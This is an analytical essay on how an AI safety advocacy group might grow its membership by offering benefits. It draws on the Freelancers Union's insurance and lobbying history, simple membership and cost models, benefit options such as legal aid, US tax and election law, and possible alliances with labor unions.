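Horowitz set up a predecessor organization in 1995 and began offering group health insurance in 2001. In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Entrepreneurial Union*, she recalls that she was looking for the "killer app" to start a new union movement and decided it was health insurance. The union bought coverage in bulk and charged fees for its services instead of dues. By 2009 it had 115,000 members, 86% more than 18 months earlier.

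That year it opened its own insurance company because other insurers kept raising their prices. New York required $17.25 million in reserves. The union put in $2.25 million and got most of the rest from foundations and the insurer Prudential. NYSHealth's *Providing Uninsured Independent Workers in New York City a Health Insurance Option* (2011) reports that the company opened six months late but covered 23,000 people by July 2010. Its plans cost $196 to $497 a month, while individual coverage in the state typically cost $500 to more than $1,000. The union had about 135,000 members by then, so at most one in six had its health insurance. The others had joined for free, and some probably did little more than read the newsletter.

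The Affordable Care Act of 2010 removed the union's advantage. From 2014, an organization could no longer restrict health coverage to its own members, as GEO notes. New York gave the union's insurer a temporary exemption, but Horowitz ended its plans after 2014 and directed members to Empire, a much larger insurer. In Freelancers Union's *A message about the 2015 plans* (2014), she said that 98% of members had been re-enrolling, but premiums would have been 14% higher than Empire's if the union had continued alone. A change in the law can evidently end a benefit even when nearly all its users renew.

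Another of the union's insurance projects, Health Republic, ended much worse. The union founded it with federal loans as a nonprofit insurer open to the general public. It offered some of the lowest prices in New York and attracted 215,000 customers, but it lost $77.5 million in 2014, and regulators closed it in November 2015. Empire Center, a think tank that favors free markets, partly blames the state for cutting premiums that were already too low. Health Republic had also counted on a federal program that was supposed to cover part of insurers' losses, but Congress barred the use of tax money for it, and the program paid 12.6% of what it owed. Insurance against job losses from AI could face the same risk if it relied on a public backstop.

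### A law for freelancers

The union's main political success came after its insurance business had shrunk. In September 2015 it launched a campaign for a New York City law against clients who don't pay freelancers. Members told their stories to council members and testified at hearings, and more than 8,000 freelancers signed a petition, according to Freelancers Union's *Freelance Isn't Free Act passes in NYC with 51 votes!* (2016). The council passed the law unanimously in October 2016. It requires written contracts for work worth $800 or more and lets freelancers sue for double the unpaid amount.

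All of the city's roughly 500,000 freelancers got this protection, whether or not they belonged to the union. *Freelancers Aren’t Free* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2017) quotes the bill's sponsor, Brad Lander, thanking the union for its leadership. Politicians tend to be generous with such thanks, but the union had clearly organized much of the campaign. By August 2024, over 2,500 freelancers had recovered more than $3 million under the law, or about $1,200 each, according to Freelancers Union's *Freelance Isn’t Free goes into effect in New York State* (2024). The state adopted a similar law in 2023, a year after the governor vetoed an earlier version over its cost, according to Publishers Weekly's *Freelance Isn’t Free Becomes Law in New York State*. Illinois and California have since passed similar laws.

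ProPublica's *Freelancers Union Inc*, a collection of tax filings, shows that the union's revenue fell from $8.7 million in 2013 to $540,000 in 2016, the year the city law passed. This fits poorly with by-product theory, in which revenue from the benefit funds the political work. The insurance may still have helped by giving the union a name and a mailing list that outlasted the income. The union now claims more than 500,000 members, but its 2024 revenue of $1.48 million is only about $3 per member.

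The law also dealt with a problem that the union said seven in ten freelancers had experienced. An AI safety organization would have to ask its members to care about a disaster that none of them had experienced, and it would face much richer opponents.

### How long growth takes

If the same number of people join every year and the same share renew, membership eventually settles at a steady level:

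steady membership = yearly recruits ÷ (1 − renewal rate)

active members = membership × active share

Suppose a cause-driven campaign recruits 20,000 people a year and half of its members renew each year. Its membership levels off at 40,000, made up of 20,000 people from this year, 10,000 from last year, 5,000 from the year before and so on. If 20% are active, it has 8,000 active members. A benefit organization with the same number of recruits and an 85% renewal rate levels off at about 133,000 members. If only 3% are active, it has 4,000 active members, and it would need 6% to match the campaign. All these inputs are illustrative.

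The 6% applies only after many years, because high renewal takes a long time to build up a large membership. If both organizations start from nothing, the benefit organization needs a much higher active share at first:

| Years of recruiting | Campaign members | Benefit organization members | Active share it needs to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20% |
| 3 | 35,000 | 51,000 | 14% |
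| 5 | 39,000 | 74,000 | 10% |
| 10 | 40,000 | 107,000 | 7% |
| Eventually | 40,000 | 133,000 | 6% |

The required active share depends heavily on renewal rates. If the benefit organization keeps 75% of its members each year, it eventually needs an active share of 10%, but if it keeps 95%, it needs 2%. The requirement also rises to 10% if the benefit organization keeps 85% of its members and the campaign keeps 70%.

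In practice, renewal rates are usually lowest in the first year. Member Jungle, which sells membership software, summarizes a survey in which the median association renewed 84% of its members overall and 74% of first-year members. Campaigns rarely publish comparable figures, but retention rates for online donors are a rough substitute. NonProfit PRO's *M+R Benchmarks 2026* reports that nonprofits retained 24% of new online donors and 66% of those who had given before. With these rates and 20,000 recruits a year, the campaign would settle at about 34,000 members and the benefit organization at about 112,000. The benefit organization would still need about 6% of its members to be active to match the campaign.

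That agreement is partly coincidence. Many associations serve a profession, and employers may pay their members' dues, so an AI safety organization would probably have a lower renewal rate. A donor who gives once after an emergency has also made a smaller commitment than someone who joins a campaign. And a high renewal rate doesn't guarantee new members. In .orgCommunity's *Rewriting the Membership Growth Playbook for 2026*, more than half of associations reported flat or declining membership.

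Assuming steady recruiting also makes the campaign look stronger than it would be, because people tend to join campaigns after a scare. If 100,000 people joined each organization every fifth year and nobody joined in between, the campaign would have about 20,600 active members just after a surge and the benefit organization about 5,400. Four years later, the campaign would have 1,300 and the benefit organization 2,800. The benefit organization would have more active members in two years out of five, the quiet years when industry lobbyists could most easily weaken a law.

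### What recruitment costs

Suppose each recruit costs $50 to find, so that both organizations spend $1 million a year on recruiting. The campaign can use all of a member's $50 annual dues, and the average member stays for two years and brings in $100. The benefit organization has $20 a year left from each member's dues after paying for the benefit, but the average member stays for 6.7 years and brings in $133. After recruitment costs, the campaign has $50 left from each recruit and the benefit organization has $83.

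The benefit organization would have to wait for that money. It would run deficits of $600,000 in its first year and $260,000 in its second, and would recover its recruiting costs only in its sixth. The campaign would break even immediately and have $500,000 for politics in its second year. If the benefit organization had to spend $100 on each recruit, for example because a rival was advertising a similar benefit, it would net only $33 per recruit and have less for politics than the campaign even in the long run.

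### Choosing the benefit

The benefits differ in how much they cost to start, how easily a rival could copy them, how closely they relate to AI safety, and how much power they give a business partner. The ratings below are rough judgments, and the costs per member assume 100,000 members, as in the earlier examples.

| Benefit | Start-up cost | Ease of copying | Link to AI safety | Risk of capture |
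|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance from its own company | Very high | Moderate | Moderate if it covers job loss | Moderate, mainly through subsidies |
| Insurance from another company | Low | High | Usually weak | High if one insurer supplies most of the income |
| Legal aid | Moderate: about $20 per member a year | Low | Moderate, strong for whistleblowers | Low if dues pay for it |
| Training | Moderate: about $11.50 per member a year | High | Moderate | High if AI companies pay for it |
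| Fraud protection | Low for a helpline | High | Moderate | Low to moderate |

Owning an insurer is the least attractive option. By 2010, the Freelancers Union needed $750 in reserves for each person it covered. Job-loss insurance would probably need more, as the unemployment fund suggests. Selling another company's car insurance is much cheaper to start, but it would attract people with no particular interest in AI.

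Fraud protection could start with a helpline. A member who gets an urgent request for money from a caller who sounds like his daughter could phone the helpline before he pays. If he has already paid, the staff could help him contact his bank and the police. If 2% of members called each year and each call cost $30, the service would cost 60 cents per member a year. Insuring members against losses is harder, because policies often exclude money that the victim sent willingly. Banks and AARP already give similar advice for free, so a helpline may add little for some members. But it would reach older people, who often have time to write to a legislator, and the organization would learn from the calls how criminals use AI.

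Legal aid looks like the best main benefit because it is hard to copy and its cases produce evidence for lobbying. Murphy's study of British teachers suggests that an organization offering it would recruit best after news stories about people in trouble.

However, it would take a while to build up. *Farewell Letter from Executive Director Rafael Espinal* (2026) reports that the Freelancers Union's legal service helped members collect just over $250,000 in unpaid invoices in a year. That is about 50 cents for each member the union claims. The service matters a great deal to the few who get paid, but most of the others probably don't know it exists.

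Training could be a useful extra, particularly for bringing neighbors together in person. As the main benefit, it would compete with free courses from AI companies.

### What American law allows

The organization's tax category determines how much political work it can do. A charity can offer donors a tax deduction, but it can't support candidates and can do only limited lobbying. Under the formula that most charities may choose, one that spends $2 million a year can use up to $250,000 of that for lobbying, and no charity can use more than $1 million.

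A social welfare organization can lobby without limit to advance its purpose, and it can support candidates as long as that isn't its main activity. Donations to it aren't tax-deductible. The Freelancers Union is one such organization. Its *Policy Advocacy* explains that it also has a charitable subsidiary, which accepts deductible donations. An AI safety group could copy this structure, with the charity running public education and the parent doing most of the lobbying.

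Labor organizations, which exist to improve working conditions, have their own tax category. They can lobby freely, but donations to them aren't deductible. An organization open to anyone worried about AI would have trouble qualifying as one. Calling itself a union wouldn't help, since even the Freelancers Union isn't a labor organization for tax purposes.

Offering member benefits makes it harder for an organization to keep its social welfare status. It has to serve the community as a whole, so the tax authorities may object if it exists mainly to provide services to its own members. It also can't sell ordinary commercial insurance as a substantial part of its work. Organizations usually handle this by putting the insurance in a taxable subsidiary or, like AARP, licensing their name to an insurer. Nonprofits generally don't owe unrelated business income tax on royalties.

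Election law affects how the organization should define membership. A nonprofit corporation can ask its members, but not the general public, to give to its political committee. Federal rules generally require those members either to pay annual dues or to reaffirm their membership each year and have a say in running the organization. Someone who once filled out a free online form might not qualify, so charging even modest dues has a legal advantage.

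Each state licenses insurance companies and the agents who sell their policies. An organization that wanted to insure members across the country would have to satisfy dozens of regulators or work with a company that had already done so. Many states also let an association buy group insurance only if it has existed for a year or more and has some purpose besides insurance. An AI safety organization would have such a purpose, but it would have to wait at least a year before offering group coverage in those states.

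Legal aid has stronger protection, because the Supreme Court has treated it as part of the freedom of association. In *NAACP v. Button* (1963), the court stopped Virginia from using its rules on soliciting legal business against the NAACP, a civil rights organization that found plaintiffs and lawyers for desegregation cases. The court soon extended this protection from political litigation to ordinary claims. In 1964 it let a railroad union recommend lawyers to injured members, and in 1971 it let another union negotiate a cap on the fees charged by the lawyers it recommended.

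The most useful precedent for a benefit organization is *United Mine Workers v. Illinois State Bar Association* (1967). The miners' union employed a salaried lawyer to handle members' injury claims, and when the Illinois bar tried to stop it, the Supreme Court sided with the union. An AI safety organization could probably hire lawyers on the same basis to help members dismissed by software. But some states regulate prepaid legal plans much like insurance, so promising to pay for any lawsuit would need more care than offering a fixed number of hours of legal help.

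### A new organization

The Freelancers Union took about eight years from its first health plans to reach 115,000 members, and 15 to win the New York City law. A new AI safety organization could move faster if it started with several million dollars and lawyers who already knew the field. But a membership body that started recruiting in January 2027 would have only two years to recruit before the presidential election in November 2028. In the example, it would have 37,000 members by then, about 1,100 of them active if the active share is 3%, and $860,000 in accumulated losses. The campaign would have 6,000 active members by the same date.

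Waiting makes sense for someone who expects the important decisions in ten or fifteen years, or who mainly wants to defend laws that others have passed, but much less sense for someone who expects those decisions within three years. Most people who think about this are unsure of the timing. If the model gives equal odds to the decisive vote coming after three years or after ten, the benefit organization needs an active share of about 9.5% to match the campaign's average strength on the day of the vote. A well-organized group might reach that share with training and local meetings, but it is more than three times the 3% assumed for people who join mainly for the benefit.

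Starting a new organization gives its founders more control, because they can write the charter, limit gifts and choose members who are likely to care about AI. They would need to be fairly sure they had time to use that control.

### An alliance

An alliance could provide members almost immediately. One percent of the AFL-CIO's nearly 15 million members would be nearly 150,000 people, more than the benefit organization in the example would ever have. These members already pay dues, and many have a representative at work who can ask them to call a senator.

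Unions are also already asking for federal AI laws. The AFL-CIO's Tech Institute is working with the Economic Policy Institute and two other groups on a series of proposals, which so far cover unemployment insurance and collective bargaining. An AI safety group could offer something the unions lack, such as engineers who can explain how hiring software works, and in return ask them to lobby for an inspection law. This exchange could begin within months. The teachers' union signed terms with Microsoft 14 months after launching its AI academy.

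An AI safety group that works through a partner can't control how hard the partner pushes. A union can sign a declaration in a week, but it is likely to save its lobbyists for bills that affect its members' pay or bring them work. Arria reports that some union leaders who have embraced AI face opposition from their members, so an agreement with a union's president might not bring the members along, and her successor might cancel it. An AI safety group should therefore probably look for partners whose members already want limits on AI, such as nurses, and ask for a definite commitment of money or staff rather than another endorsement.

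The Freelancers Union could be a partner too. Its members include writers and designers, whose work AI can often imitate, and it has campaigned successfully for several laws. In June 2026 it appointed Andrea Gordillo, who had helped strengthen its legal clinic, as executive director (Freelancers Union, *Welcoming Our New Executive Director, Andrea Gordillo*, 2026). A $300,000 grant for legal help with AI would equal a fifth of the union's 2024 revenue, making the AI safety group an important funder. Freelancers could reasonably ask whether the group was starting to set their union's agenda.

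### A small benefit for an existing campaign

A campaign could also add a modest benefit for its existing members. Suppose it spends $5 per member each year on a fraud helpline and a short phone call with a lawyer. With 20,000 recruits a year and $50 dues, the benefit pays for itself if it raises the renewal rate from 50% to 55%. If renewal rises to 60%, membership levels off at 50,000 instead of 40,000, and the campaign has an extra $250,000 a year after paying for the benefit. The additional members might not be active, but keeping them would not hurt the campaign politically.

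A campaign could start offering legal advice by phone within a few months, since it could hire an outside law firm or helpline and wouldn't need an insurance license. The membership would also stay focused on AI, because people would still join mainly for the cause. But the benefit would be too small to attract many people who don't care about AI, so the campaign would remain much smaller than a successful benefit organization, and some members would still leave over five quiet years.

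For a group that can't tell whether it has three years or fifteen, the small benefit and an alliance look like the better starting points. Neither prevents the group from building something larger later, and the small benefit would help it decide whether to try. A lottery like the one suggested for the teachers' AI academy would show whether the benefit improved renewal, and giving it to 5,000 members for a year would cost about $25,000. If more of them renewed but stayed politically silent, the group would have a reason to keep the benefit small.
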